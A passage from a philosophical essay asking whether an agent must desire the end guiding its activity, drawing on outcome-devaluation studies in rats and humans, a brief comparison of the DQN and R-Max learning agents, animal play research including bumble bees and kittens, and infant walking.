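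These designs separate the two parts of full desire. DQN assigns a value to opening the door without representing the room beyond it. If the programmers made the room worthless, DQN would keep opening the door until enough unrewarded visits lowered its estimate. If they changed the room's entry in R-Max's table of rewards, R-Max would choose differently on its next move. So if a high score guides DQN's play, DQN is a candidate for an agent that pursues an end without a full desire for it. R-Max is a much weaker candidate, because it represents the outcome and changes its behaviour when the outcome's value changes.

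## Testing whether the agent wants the end

An experimenter can make a rat's food disgusting and see whether the rat still works for it, though nobody can edit the rat's values as a programmer can edit R-Max's. This method, called outcome devaluation, is the most direct test for a full desire in a creature that can't say what it wants.

### Pellets and nausea

The first report of such an experiment with illness came in 1981 from two Cambridge psychologists, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the procedure, which has three stages:

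1. **Training.** Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** Some of the rats eat pellets and then receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After several such pairings they eat fewer pellets. For the other rats, the pellets and the illness come at separate times.
3. **Test.** The rats can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces anything.

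The rats that had become ill after eating pellets, and so had learned to dislike them, pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so sluggishness from illness would not explain the difference.

A rat in this experiment has learned at one time that pressing the lever brings pellets, and at another that pellets are paired with nausea. It has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it found disgusting. If it presses less at the first opportunity, it therefore seems to have combined the two lessons. Its pressing must then have depended on some representation of the pellets and on how good they were, which is what we would expect if it had a full desire for them.

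The test has to run without food because a disgusting pellet after each press would discourage pressing directly. Even a rat that pressed automatically, without representing pellets at all, would soon stop. When no pellets come, both groups learn only that pressing no longer brings food. But all the rats gradually stop pressing, so the difference between the groups has to appear early.

An experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how much the delivery of food can change the result. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The rats first worked for water, then for sugar solution in a single 30-minute session. Eight rats received the injection immediately after that session, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar. The two injection groups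 had worked at similar rates during the sugar session, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times.

In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the final action less often than the others did, but the initial action just as often. When they could later earn sugar again, they quickly cut down on both. Someone who saw only this later session might have concluded that the initial action had depended on the current value of the sugar all along.

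### A value the rat hasn't learned

The initial action may have survived because the rats didn't yet know they disliked the sugar. They had been ill once, but hadn't tasted sugar since. In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately after the sugar session, then let half of them taste sugar again and gave the rest water. The rats that had tasted the sugar performed the initial action less in the test. Tasting it made no difference to the final action.

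Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning. On their account, a rat has to taste the sugar and find it unpleasant before the change affects an action some distance from the reward. Until then, the rat is working for something that would disgust it, but it may still fully desire the sugar because it values it as it did before. A proposed counterexample therefore has to show that the end has lost its value *for the agent*, not just that the experimenter did something that should have had that effect.

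The final action raises the opposite worry, because it changed even in rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian process, in which a thing that regularly precedes food becomes attractive itself. The lever or chain nearest to the sugar may lose its appeal when the sugar does. A rat could then avoid the lever because it associates the lever with something nasty, without any expectation about what pressing will bring. So a fall in responding is good evidence that the value of the outcome matters to the animal, but weaker evidence that it was acting to get that outcome.

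In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) describe a classic study in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods. After the experimenters paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for that food in particular. A general loss of energy or appetite wouldn't explain this, because it would have reduced both actions.

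### The effect of longer training

In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once they had learned to dislike the food. Rats with 500 rewarded presses still pressed about as much as rats that liked the food. Psychologists call such a persistent response a habit and explain it by a link between a stimulus and a response, so that the sight of the lever triggers pressing whether or not the rat still likes the food.

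Habits interest opponents of the desire requirement because a rat with a habit keeps performing an action that used to earn food it now rejects. But practice does not reliably produce habits. According to Eder and Dignath, many devaluation studies found no habit even after extensive training. In others, animals worked less for the devalued food but didn't stop altogether, and some researchers took the remaining responses as evidence of habit. Eder and Dignath suggest that the animal may instead be checking whether the action still produces nothing, or that the food may have kept some of its value.

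The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast gets it twice as many pellets. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and pressing faster makes little difference. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that rats on ratio schedules remained sensitive to the value of the food, and that this sensitivity appeared to grow with training.

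In *A Theory of Actions and Habits*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) propose that an animal's sensitivity to value depends on the correlation it experiences between how fast it acts and how much reward it gets. A rat that is still learning presses at different speeds, so it can find out how its speed affects the reward. A well-practised rat on an interval schedule presses steadily, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it stopped. The theory fits the contrast between the schedules, though rats on interval schedules have sometimes remained sensitive to value after many sessions. The kind of action can matter too, since after equally long training, rats have gone on pressing a lever for a devalued food while cutting back on pulling a chain for another devalued food. We therefore can't infer that an animal has stopped wanting an end merely because it has pursued that end hundreds of times.

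### Dickinson's two criteria

Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends both on the current value of its outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. He and Cecilia Heyes argued in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by a desire and a belief only if experiments show that the two work together in this way. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the food, and for the belief by leaving the food as it is and changing what the action does.

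Suppose a rat receives a pellet in 10 per cent of the seconds in which it presses and never at other times. We can measure the difference that pressing makes by subtracting the probability of food without a press from the probability with one:

Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press) = 0.10 − 0 = 0.10

Now suppose that free pellets also arrive in 10 per cent of the seconds in which the rat does not press. Food follows a press as often as before, and the pellets are just as good, but Δ*P* is zero. If the rat was pressing because pressing brought food, it should slow down. On an omission schedule, pressing cancels the food, so Δ*P* is negative and the rat should stop.

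Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on the agent valuing the outcome, so no experiment could find a goal-directed action, in his sense, whose agent didn't want the outcome. When psychologists report that an overtrained rat's lever pressing is not goal-directed, they mean that it doesn't depend on the value of the food. An end might still guide the pressing, because an activity could stay on course for an outcome that the agent doesn't value. Dickinson's definition therefore doesn't settle whether an agent must desire the end that guides its activity.

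The demand for sensitivity to causes may also be too strict. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as fast, so running toward the bowl drove it away and walking away brought it closer. The chicks kept running toward it. By Dickinson's standard, this is evidence against the idea that they approached because they believed approaching would bring food.

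Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected to this approach and favoured a more evolutionary one. Outside Hershberger's runway, going toward food nearly always gets a chick closer to it. A chick could therefore believe this with good reason and keep believing it after a few strange trials. People have similar trouble when someone reverses the controls of a familiar machine, and we don't conclude that they didn't know what the controls did.

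Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk psychology won't go away*, reply that this kind of evolutionary reasoning protects the belief from any contrary evidence. They present data on omission schedules suggesting that the animals' persistence isn't just a reasonable reluctance to give up an old belief, though they don't claim that a single experiment can settle the matter. On these schedules, the animal gets a reward for staying away, and the reward makes it approach again, whereas an animal that understood the arrangement would keep staying away.

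The chick's approach to the food may be irrational, but an agent can meet the desire requirement without understanding how its actions work. A chick might badly want the food and be unable to learn that it should walk away from it to get it. Butterfill's unreflective agents also want an outcome without being aware of why their actions serve it. When judging a counterexample, we should therefore give more weight to a failed test of value than to a failed test of cause.

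An agent that keeps acting after an outcome has been devalued does not necessarily still want that outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, point out that a change in an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the agent knows that the action produces the outcome. A rat may intensely dislike food pellets and still press the lever that delivers them because it no longer connects pressing with pellets. Whether the rat eats the pellets is therefore better evidence of whether it wants them than whether it presses the lever.

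### Children under two

Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Dickinson adapted the test for young children in 2008. The children learned two actions on a touchscreen, each of which played a different set of video clips. The experimenters then showed one set until the children tired of it, and let them choose between the actions when neither played any clips.

Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019) review this study and a similar one in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*. The first study grouped children by age, at 16 to 27 months, 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months. Jacquey and colleagues conclude that before the age of two, children can't choose between two actions according to which one leads to the outcome they want. The age is approximate, since the youngest group included some children just over two. The other study compared children of 14, 19 and 24 months.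 Those under two performed an action no more often when it led to something they wanted than when it had an unspecified effect.

These results are surprising because much younger babies seem to act for the sake of outcomes. Jacquey and colleagues also report that seven-month-olds pull a cloth to reach an object, and that ten-month-olds who push a button anticipate the video it produces. A baby can therefore expect a result without adjusting its choice of action when the result becomes more or less attractive.

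One explanation of the results is that babies lack full desires for the outcomes of their actions. Another is that the choice test is too hard for them, since they must remember two outcomes, connect each with its action and apply a recent change in value without seeing either outcome. A baby could fail at any of these steps and still want a toy that is in front of it. An easier test would let the baby tire of the toy and then check whether it still pulls the cloth. Until babies have taken a test like that, the results are a reason to be cautious about saying that an infant who searches for a hidden toy wants it, but they don't show that the infant doesn't want it.

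Training affects the results in children as it does in rats. Preschool children who practised two actions with both available later avoided the one that led to a clip they were tired of. Children who practised the actions one at a time chose equally between them, although they had performed each action as often as the first group. Dickinson suggests that a child who has only one thing to do, and does it steadily, rarely notices what happens when she doesn't do it.

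### Adults who keep pressing

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer practice produced habits in human adults too. Thirty-one volunteers pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each volunteer then ate one kind of snack until it lost its appeal. When the keys no longer delivered snacks, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

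De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits in people through longer training, and failed each time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment. In another, 74 students pressed a left or right foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist on the same side. One group practiced twice with each warning signal and the other practiced 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal on that side, but the longer practice did not make this more common.

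The failures are hard to attribute to chance. Given the effect Tricomi reported, eight people per group should have been enough, and de Wit and colleagues used at least 24. They acknowledge that the calculation is only a rough guide for tasks that differ from Tricomi's.

Two later groups of researchers, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of longer training. But most participants in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten. Pool and Gera concluded that a single day was enough to form a habit. If so, these participants were pressing for food they no longer wanted, which makes them possible counterexamples to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity.

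Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these participants still wanted the food. People who have eaten their fill know they won't have to eat what they earn during the test. They may want to take it home, or think that earning more counts as doing better. Some may also have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or in a hurry.

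To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of food. Students pressed keys in response to abstract images and earned diamonds or gold bars of equal value. Each second that an image was on the screen, a reward had a one in ten chance of becoming available. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 55 completed two blocks of training in one day and 52 completed twelve blocks over three days. The students then read that there was a crisis and that one of the rewards would now reduce their money.

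The researchers scored each student by comparing the change in pressing for the two rewards:

score = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

A student might press three times a second for each reward before the message, and afterwards three times a second for the valued reward and once a second for the devalued one. That student would score (3 − 3) − (1 − 3) = 2, while a student who ignored the message would score 0.

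Longer training did not make the students less sensitive to value. A statistical analysis divided them into a group of 71 who adjusted strongly to the message and a group of 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 still scored above zero. Of the 55 students with one day of training, 31 (56 per cent) were strong adjusters, compared with 40 of the 52 (77 per cent) with three days. If one day had been enough to form a lasting habit, two more days of practice should not have made students more responsive.

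Students who pressed more persistently tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant (the rank correlation between the difference in ratings and the behaviour score was 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the change in how much people liked the food and the change in their pressing. They found no such correlation for changes in reported hunger.

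These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted that the students would form a single group, but they found two. Their explanation can still be tested, because they asked people how much they liked each reward as well as counting their key presses. An average fall in liking across a group doesn't show that a particular person has stopped wanting the reward, so most of the adults in these experiments who seemed to pursue something they didn't want are poor counterexamples.

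People do have habits, and time pressure can reveal them. When experiments force people to respond very quickly, they give practised responses that are no longer appropriate, but they respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. De Wit and colleagues add that a person who goes on responding may have weak control over her actions rather than a strong habit. They favour this explanation for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who continue to avoid a shock that can't happen.

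An everyday habit can also serve a larger end. Eder and Dignath describe a man named Tom who opens a beer after work whether or not he is thirsty or likes the taste. He wants to enjoy his evening, and drinking the beer may still be part of how he does that. Making the beer taste worse would test his desire for the taste but not his desire to enjoy the evening.

### When the desire has gone

Suppose an overtrained rat refuses to eat the pellets but still presses the lever that used to produce them. The refusal is evidence that the rat doesn't want the pellets, which makes its continued pressing evidence that the habit doesn't depend on wanting them. On accounts that define an act's function by past selection, the pressing is still *for* getting pellets, even without the desire. But the case refutes the desire requirement only if getting pellets still guides the pressing.

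One answer is that the pressing is merely a leftover habit. The sight of the lever triggers it, and nothing about the pellets affects how it continues. The rat is then like a man who absent-mindedly takes the road to his office on a Saturday. On this view, no end involving pellets guides the rat's habit, so the habit isn't a counterexample.

The other answer is that a habit can be guided toward an end without the agent wanting that end. A rat crosses the cage to the lever from wherever it is and adjusts its paw to press it. The value of the pellets might affect only whether the rat starts, while its activity is still directed at getting them. Similarly, a salmon can stay on course for a stream that has dried up. If this is right, the overtrained rat is pursuing an end it does not fully desire.

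The adjustments of the rat's paw don't support this second answer, however, because the rat would make the same adjustments if its end were only to push the lever down. To tell the two ends apart, we could jam the lever and offer a chain that the rat has previously pulled for the same pellets. If it turned to the chain, and did so more than a rat that had pulled the chain for a different food, getting pellets could plausibly be the end guiding it, even though it refused to eat them. If it kept pawing at the lever or wandered off, the pellets would explain only how the habit arose. Without evidence that the rat would turn to the chain in this way, the leftover view is the better account of the pellets.

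Some rats behave in a way that falls between these two descriptions. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which rats learned that certain signals predicted sucrose or food pellets, and separately learned to pull a chain for one and press a lever for the other. After the experimenters paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for it overall, but the signal for that food still increased the action that had earned it. One explanation is that the signal activates a representation of which food is coming, whatever the food's value, and this representation prompts the matching action.

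This is closer to a counterexample than a blind habit is, because a representation of the outcome selects the action even though the outcome has lost at least some of its value. But a representation can select an action at the start without keeping it on course. The loss of value may also have been incomplete. In a similar experiment, a signal for a lemonade made people work harder for it. The signal stopped having this effect once the lemonade tasted bad and people had to drink what they earned soon afterwards. When they could take it away in bottles instead, the effect disappeared at first but returned in the second part of the test.

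The overtrained rat may be a better counterexample if we take its end to be pushing the lever down, which does seem to guide its movements. If the rat valued pushing the lever only as a means to pellets, it should now be pursuing an end that it doesn't value. A defender of the requirement could reply that after hundreds of rewards the rat has come to like pressing for its own sake. We could test this by seeing whether the rat will do some other task to reach a lever that produces nothing. The defender could also say that the lowered lever is a target of the rat's motor system and not of the rat, like the finger positions in Buehler's apple example. That reply is harder to test, and it would apply equally to a rat that was still hungry for pellets.

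## Judging a case: animal play

A rat that keeps pushing a useless lever is a laboratory oddity, but young animals regularly do things that bring no immediate reward. Puppies wrestle without hurting each other, and kittens stalk string they can't eat. An opponent of the desire requirement can argue that the end of this play is skill in adult life, which no puppy or kitten desires.

### Practice for adult life

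The argument depends on a theory from Groos's *The Play of Animals* (1896). Groos asked why young animals make the movements of hunting and fighting before they need to hunt or fight. Herbert Spencer had explained play as an outlet for surplus energy. Groos valued that explanation but found it incomplete, and he doubted that an animal always needs spare energy to play.

In his own explanation, Groos argued that an instinct that appeared only when the animal first needed it would have to work almost perfectly at once. A young tiger that had never practised springing and seizing would starve when its parents stopped feeding it, because its prey would escape. An animal that can learn doesn't need such perfect instincts. Natural selection can therefore favour animals whose instincts are rough but appear early, so that they can improve through practice while their parents still feed them. Groos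 even suggested that animals have a youth because they must play.

No young animal has this end in view, but Groos saw that the same is true of the remote ends of most activities. A predator creeps to get close enough to spring, springs to seize its prey, and seizes it to eat. Eating nourishes the animal, and all of this helps to preserve the species. Groos allowed that a fox might have the taste of its prey in mind, but he thought only a reflecting human could think of preserving the species, and that even humans hardly ever do. As with eating lunch and having descendants, a remote result like this matters to the desire requirement only if it guides the activity.

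Pruss (2019), in *Two ways to pursue y for the sake of z*, describes how an animal's play could be for something it has no thought of. Sometimes an agent benefits from pursuing a goal rather than from reaching it. Pruss supposes that lion cubs play in order to grow strong, though this isn't their own reason for playing. Their nature directs their play toward strength, so he says that the end of strength causes play to be an end for them. On this account, strength need not guide their play.

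### Seeking the act

Wallace Craig, an American who studied doves, argued in 1918 that instinctive behaviour often begins with a restless search and ends with what he called a consummatory act, such as eating or mating. One of his examples was a young male dove that had never had a nest. The bird took up the posture for calling from a nest, seemed dissatisfied, and tried one corner after another. When it got a nest, it tried it out like any other place, without recognising it, and found that it suited the posture. The dove was apparently looking for somewhere to perform the act without knowing what it was looking for.

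Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), concluded that an animal seeks to perform an act rather than to achieve its biological result. He described a tame, well-fed starling that flew up from its perch, snapped at empty air, and went through the motions of killing and swallowing a fly.

If Lorenz is right, a cat can want to stalk and pounce without wanting any of their usual results. This isn't a counterexample to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity, because a result the animal doesn't seek may not guide it either. Catching flies explains why starlings make these movements, but there was no fly for this starling to adjust its movements to.

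Lorenz's conclusion also doesn't fit every hunt. Groos quotes a report of a marten that would play for hours with the birds people brought it if it had already eaten, but devoured them at once when it was hungry. The hungry marten seems to have wanted the meal as well as the act, so the same animal's attacks can serve different ends even if the first movements look the same.

### How to recognise play

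Some scholars have called play undefinable, or even denied that it exists, as Burghardt, in *The Genesis of Animal Play*, acknowledges. Most research on animal play concerns mammals, but Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, says that researchers have recorded it in a wide range of other vertebrates and even in invertebrates. To compare such different animals, he proposed five criteria, which Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, set out as follows:

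1. The behaviour has no obvious immediate use where it occurs, such as getting food, a mate or shelter.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
3. It differs in form from behaviour that has an immediate use.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a fixed and unvarying way.
5. The animal begins it when relaxed and not under stress.

Behaviour can meet all five criteria for play and still have an end, since a kitten can try hard to catch a string even if catching it is useless. If we judge that a kitten's stalking meets the second criterion because we assume that the kitten enjoys it, we can't then cite the fact that it is play as evidence that the kitten wants to do it.

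Alexander Rosenberg argued in 1990 that evolutionary biology can't explain play as we ordinarily understand it. Allen and Bekoff (1994), in *Intentionality, Social Play, and Definition*, find two arguments in his paper. One is that play involves imitating serious behaviour, which requires an animal to represent its own behaviour as a pretence. Social play requires even more, because a dog that bites in play must want the other dog to believe that it wants to bite only in play. Rosenberg thought that evolutionary biology couldn't explain mental states with content like this, and so couldn't explain play.

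Rosenberg's other argument is that we identify play by its function, as we do clocks. Clocks work in so many different ways that no single theory explains what they all do and how and why they do it. He thought instances of play likewise have causes and effects too varied for a single evolutionary explanation.

Allen and Bekoff reply that children start to pretend at about twelve months, when they are unlikely to represent even their own motives, let alone someone else's beliefs about those motives. Rosenberg must therefore either deny that these children are playing or accept that play doesn't need such elaborate thoughts. Biologists also try to explain how animals recognise their kin and how humans came to speak, although both abilities seem to involve representation. And they apply the same theories of predation to lions and to plants that trap insects, even though the two catch their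 prey in completely different ways.

These replies refute the claim that an evolutionary explanation of play is impossible, but they do not settle whether play has one benefit, several or none. Allen and Bekoff accept that play could turn out to be a side effect of having a complex nervous system. They recommend starting with clear examples, looking for similarities, and revising the definition as evidence comes in.

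The disagreement matters here because, on Rosenberg's analysis, any animal that plays with another has complicated desires about its partner's beliefs. Social play could then never provide an example of a simple agent without desires. Allen and Bekoff treat what a playing animal represents as a question to investigate. We can judge the kitten without deciding whether its stalking is really play, because the requirement applies either way.

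### Whether play makes animals skilful

Groos inferred that play improves skill mainly from the fact that young hunters need skill. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of play's effect on skill. It is also not always clear what play is practice for. Groos thought that mock fighting mainly prepares animals for contests over mates, but Allen and Bekoff report Sergio Pellis's observation that the social play of many rodents resembles mating rather than fighting.

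In a 1980 study by Tim Caro, some kittens had objects to play with and others did not. Object play had no discernible effect on how the cats later dealt with prey. This result is hard to interpret, since a kitten without toys can still chase tails, but it does not support the idea that kittens stalk string because doing so makes them better hunters.

Lynda Sharpe studied whether play fighting makes wild meerkats in the Kalahari better fighters. She recorded how often young meerkats play-fought and which of them won, and compared this with their later success. In *Play fighting does not affect subsequent fighting success in wild meerkats* (2005), she reported that those that had play-fought more were no better at winning later play fights and no more likely to win serious fights as adults. All the meerkats she compared had played, so she couldn't rule out that a little play is necessary and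 more adds nothing. But if the main benefit of play fighting were skill in fighting, we would expect the meerkats that played most to win more often.

Other skills may depend more on play. Andreas Berghänel and colleagues found in 2015 that young Assamese macaques that played more actively acquired motor skills earlier but grew more slowly. An activity that slows growth is less likely to be a mere side effect, because selection would tend to remove it unless it brought some benefit.

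In *Mammalian Play: Training for the Unexpected* (2001), Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff suggested another benefit of play, that it teaches mammals to recover from sudden shocks, such as losing their balance, and to cope emotionally with surprises. On their account, playing animals deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage, switching between movements they control well and movements that make them briefly lose control. Sharpe's result doesn't directly count against this hypothesis, because an animal could get better at recovering from a fall without winning more fights.

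Even if play produces skill, skill guides the play only if the play responds to how skilful the animal has become. Groos quotes a possible example from a diary kept by the sister of the biologist George Romanes. In 1881 a pet monkey got hold of a hearth-brush and unscrewed its handle. It tried to screw the handle back in, starting with the wrong end, then turned it round and kept trying until the thread caught. It immediately unscrewed the handle and started again. When it could do this fairly well, it stopped and found something else to do.

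If the monkey's end had been a brush with its handle in place, it would have had no reason to take the brush apart again. It stopped once it had mastered the task, as we would expect if mastery was its end, but also if the brush had begun to bore it. We could test this by giving it a brush with a worn thread, so that practice brought no improvement. If it lost interest after about as many attempts as before, boredom would be the better explanation. Even if mastery did guide it, the monkey is a poor counterexample to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity. The diary attributes its persistence to "the desire to achieve an object for the sake of achieving an object", and it is hard to see why else the monkey would have worked so hard for no reward.

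### Bumble bees and balls

Researchers have tested more directly whether bumble bees find play rewarding. In an earlier study, they noticed that bees that had learned to roll balls for a reward also rolled them when there was nothing to gain. Galpayage Dona and colleagues then let 45 bees walk from their nest to a supply of nectar and pollen along a clear path. Nine wooden balls that could roll lay on one side of the path, and nine that were stuck to the floor lay on the other.

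The experiment ran for three hours a day over 18 days. The bees rolled balls 910 times, although rolling never produced food. Individual bees rolled balls between 1 and 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the area with movable balls 118 times and the area with fixed balls 99 times, a difference that was not significant. After their first roll, they entered the area with movable balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times.

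The researchers considered several practical explanations for the rolling. The bees didn't seem to be looking for food, since they never bit the balls or extended their tongues toward them. Also, 37 of the 45 rolled balls on at least one more day after they had fed at the feeders. Mating doesn't seem to explain the rolling either, since the males touched the balls 528 times without making mating movements. Nor were the bees clearing the way to the food, since they rolled balls in various directions, sometimes toward the path, and often kept rolling them after reaching a wall.

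In a second experiment, 13 bees at most three days old at the start rolled an average of 11 balls each, while 33 bees at least ten days old rolled an average of 4. The balls were equally new to both groups, so novelty doesn't explain the difference. In the first experiment, bees rolled balls most often between the ages of three and seven days, which overlaps with a period when parts of the bee's brain are changing rapidly. Groos would have expected young animals to play more, but the researchers didn't test whether rolling balls made bees better at handling flowers.

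The third experiment tested whether the activity was rewarding. For two days, 42 female bees reached their food through a chamber that alternated between yellow and blue every 20 minutes. Half the bees found movable balls there only when the chamber was yellow, and the other half only when it was blue. Each bee then chose between a yellow chamber and a blue one, with no balls in either.

The bees had an overall bias toward yellow, but they were significantly more likely to choose a colour if they had found balls in a chamber of that colour. The published statistical model gives a coefficient of 1.696 with a standard error of 0.761, so the odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 (*e*^1.696) times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for the others. The estimate is rough because there were so few bees, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.2 to 24.

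The bees couldn't see any balls when they chose, so the sight of a ball can't have triggered their approach. They must have learned to associate the colour with something they found rewarding. But the other chamber had been empty during training instead of holding fixed balls, so the bees might have liked having objects around them rather than rolling them. Their preference for movable balls in the first experiment makes rolling the more likely attraction. The result still doesn't show a full desire to roll balls, because the researchers didn't lower the value of rolling to see whether the bees would do less of it.

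Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that ball rolling isn't goal-directed, partly because the bees didn't get faster at it. This is weak evidence, because a bee might have an end that doesn't require speed. The varied directions in which the bees rolled the balls are better evidence. In the earlier study, bees that had learned to roll a ball to a particular place for a reward presumably adjusted their rolling to get it there. No destination seems to guide bees at play. They are therefore not a counterexample, because their rolling isn't guided by a separate outcome that they don't want.

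### A kitten and a string

A kitten's play, unlike the bees', seems directed at an outcome, so it is a better test of the requirement. The activity is stalking and pouncing, and the agent is the whole kitten, which coordinates its eyes, legs and claws. The two obvious candidates for the end are catching the string and becoming a skilled hunter.

Groos describes how a kitten lies still, creeps forward, springs, and seizes an object with its teeth and claws. If the object is close or hanging, the kitten grabs at it with its claws instead, so its method depends on where the object is. To confirm that catching the object guides the kitten, we could jerk the object aside while the kitten stalks it, or put a chair in the way, and see whether the kitten adjusts. To show that hunting skill also guides it, we would need to find that it changes its play to practice what it does badly, and nothing in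 Groos's description suggests this.

The kitten's behavior after a catch makes its end less clear. Groos noticed that when a ball stops rolling, a kitten taps it to set it moving and chases it again. If the kitten's end were to have the ball, it would have succeeded once the ball lay still under its paw. Its end may instead be to catch the ball, or to prolong a chase that includes many catches. To test this, we could let the kitten choose between a string that goes limp when caught and one that pulls free. A kitten that preferred the second would seem to value the chase more than holding the string.

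Groos thought that at first the sight of a moving object was enough to set off a kitten's whole series of movements. He believed a kitten becomes somewhat aware of pretending only after playing the same game many times. We could test whether a kitten represents the string by pulling the string behind a box and seeing whether the kitten goes to wait at the other end. As with *Portia* and its prey, waiting there would be weaker evidence that the kitten represents *catching* the string.

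Outcome devaluation could test whether catching the string has any value for the kitten. In another room, we could let the kitten catch strings soaked in something it finds disgusting, until it pulls away from any string that touches its mouth. We could then let it stalk a string that stays just out of reach. If it stalked less than kittens that had caught clean strings, catching the string probably mattered to it. If it stalked and pounced as accurately as before, it might be pursuing an end it no longer valued. We would still have to check that the catch had lost its value, and not just the taste of string.

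Hunger might also affect the result. Sarah Hall and John Bradshaw reported in 1998 that adult cats played more intensely with toys when they were hungry, which suggests that play and hunting share some motivation. Groos thought we can't be sure whether a young kitten takes a toy for real prey. If it does, the kitten may be trying to get a meal.

| What the kitten might be after | Does it guide the stalking? | Does the kitten want it? | Effect on the desire requirement |
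|---|---|---|---|
| Catching the string | Yes, if the kitten adjusts when the string moves | Probably, but this needs a test of value | A counterexample only if catching has no value for the kitten, even as part of the chase |
| Skill in hunting | Probably not | Almost certainly not | None, unless skill turns out to guide the play |
| Playing | It is the activity itself and not a separate outcome | Yes, if the kitten seeks out chances to play | None, because the requirement concerns the end |

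A defender may reply that we don't need to test whether the kitten values the catch, because its desire to play is enough to explain what it does. The defender doesn't need this reply against the argument from hunting skill, since skill doesn't seem to guide the play. Against an argument based on catching the string, the reply replaces the desire requirement with the weaker claim that an agent must desire either the end or the activity. A kitten that wanted to play but set no value on catching the string would still refute the original requirement.

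The defender could try to recover the original requirement by arguing that a kitten that wants to play at catching a string must also want to catch it. This is plausible if the kitten would lose interest in a string it could never catch. But cats also chase a laser pointer's spot, which they can't catch. That could mean a cat values the chase whether or not it ends in a catch, or that it wants to catch the spot every time and doesn't learn that it can't. Only the first explanation would help the opponent. Even then, the case would count against the narrower requirement for intentional action only if the cat was chasing the spot intentionally.

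## Judging a case: children's practice

Hunting skill probably doesn't guide a kitten's play. A child learning to walk is a harder case, because the child spends much of the day using the skill being learned and lives among people who already have it. The child's practice would refute the desire requirement if improvement were the end that guided it and the child didn't want to improve.

A postman who walks ten miles a day practises walking only in the sense that he does it often and gets fitter. A pianist who repeats the four bars she keeps getting wrong practises in a stronger sense, because what she plays depends on what she can't yet play well. Improvement guides only the stronger kind of practice, so we have to ask which kind a child is doing.

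### Steps, falls and destinations

Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, filmed the free play of more than 130 infants aged 12 to 19 months in a playroom and another 15 at home, for 15 to 60 minutes at a time. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The daily totals in the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*, 14,208 steps and 102 falls, are these averages multiplied by six.

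*The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) compares 12-month-olds who had recently started walking with 12-month-olds who were experienced crawlers. The new walkers fell more often.

| Average for 12-month-olds | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per hour | 636 | 1,456 |
| Metres per hour | 100 | 297 |
| Falls per hour | 17 | 32 |
| Share of time in motion | 20% | 33% |

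The walkers fell more because they moved more. On these averages, a new walker falls about once every 46 steps and a crawler about once every 37.

It is still puzzling that an infant who crawls well persists with walking, which it does badly. It may want to become a good walker, but Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda point out that it presumably can't know that walking will eventually serve it better. They argue that it doesn't need to know, because walking has immediate benefits. At 13 months, new walkers went to get distant objects 12 times an hour and crawlers 4 times. Walkers carried things 43 times an hour and crawlers 6 times. These comparisons are between different infants, so restless infants might both walk earlier and carry more. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda accept that nobody knows what prompts an infant's first steps, which it takes before experiencing any of the benefits.

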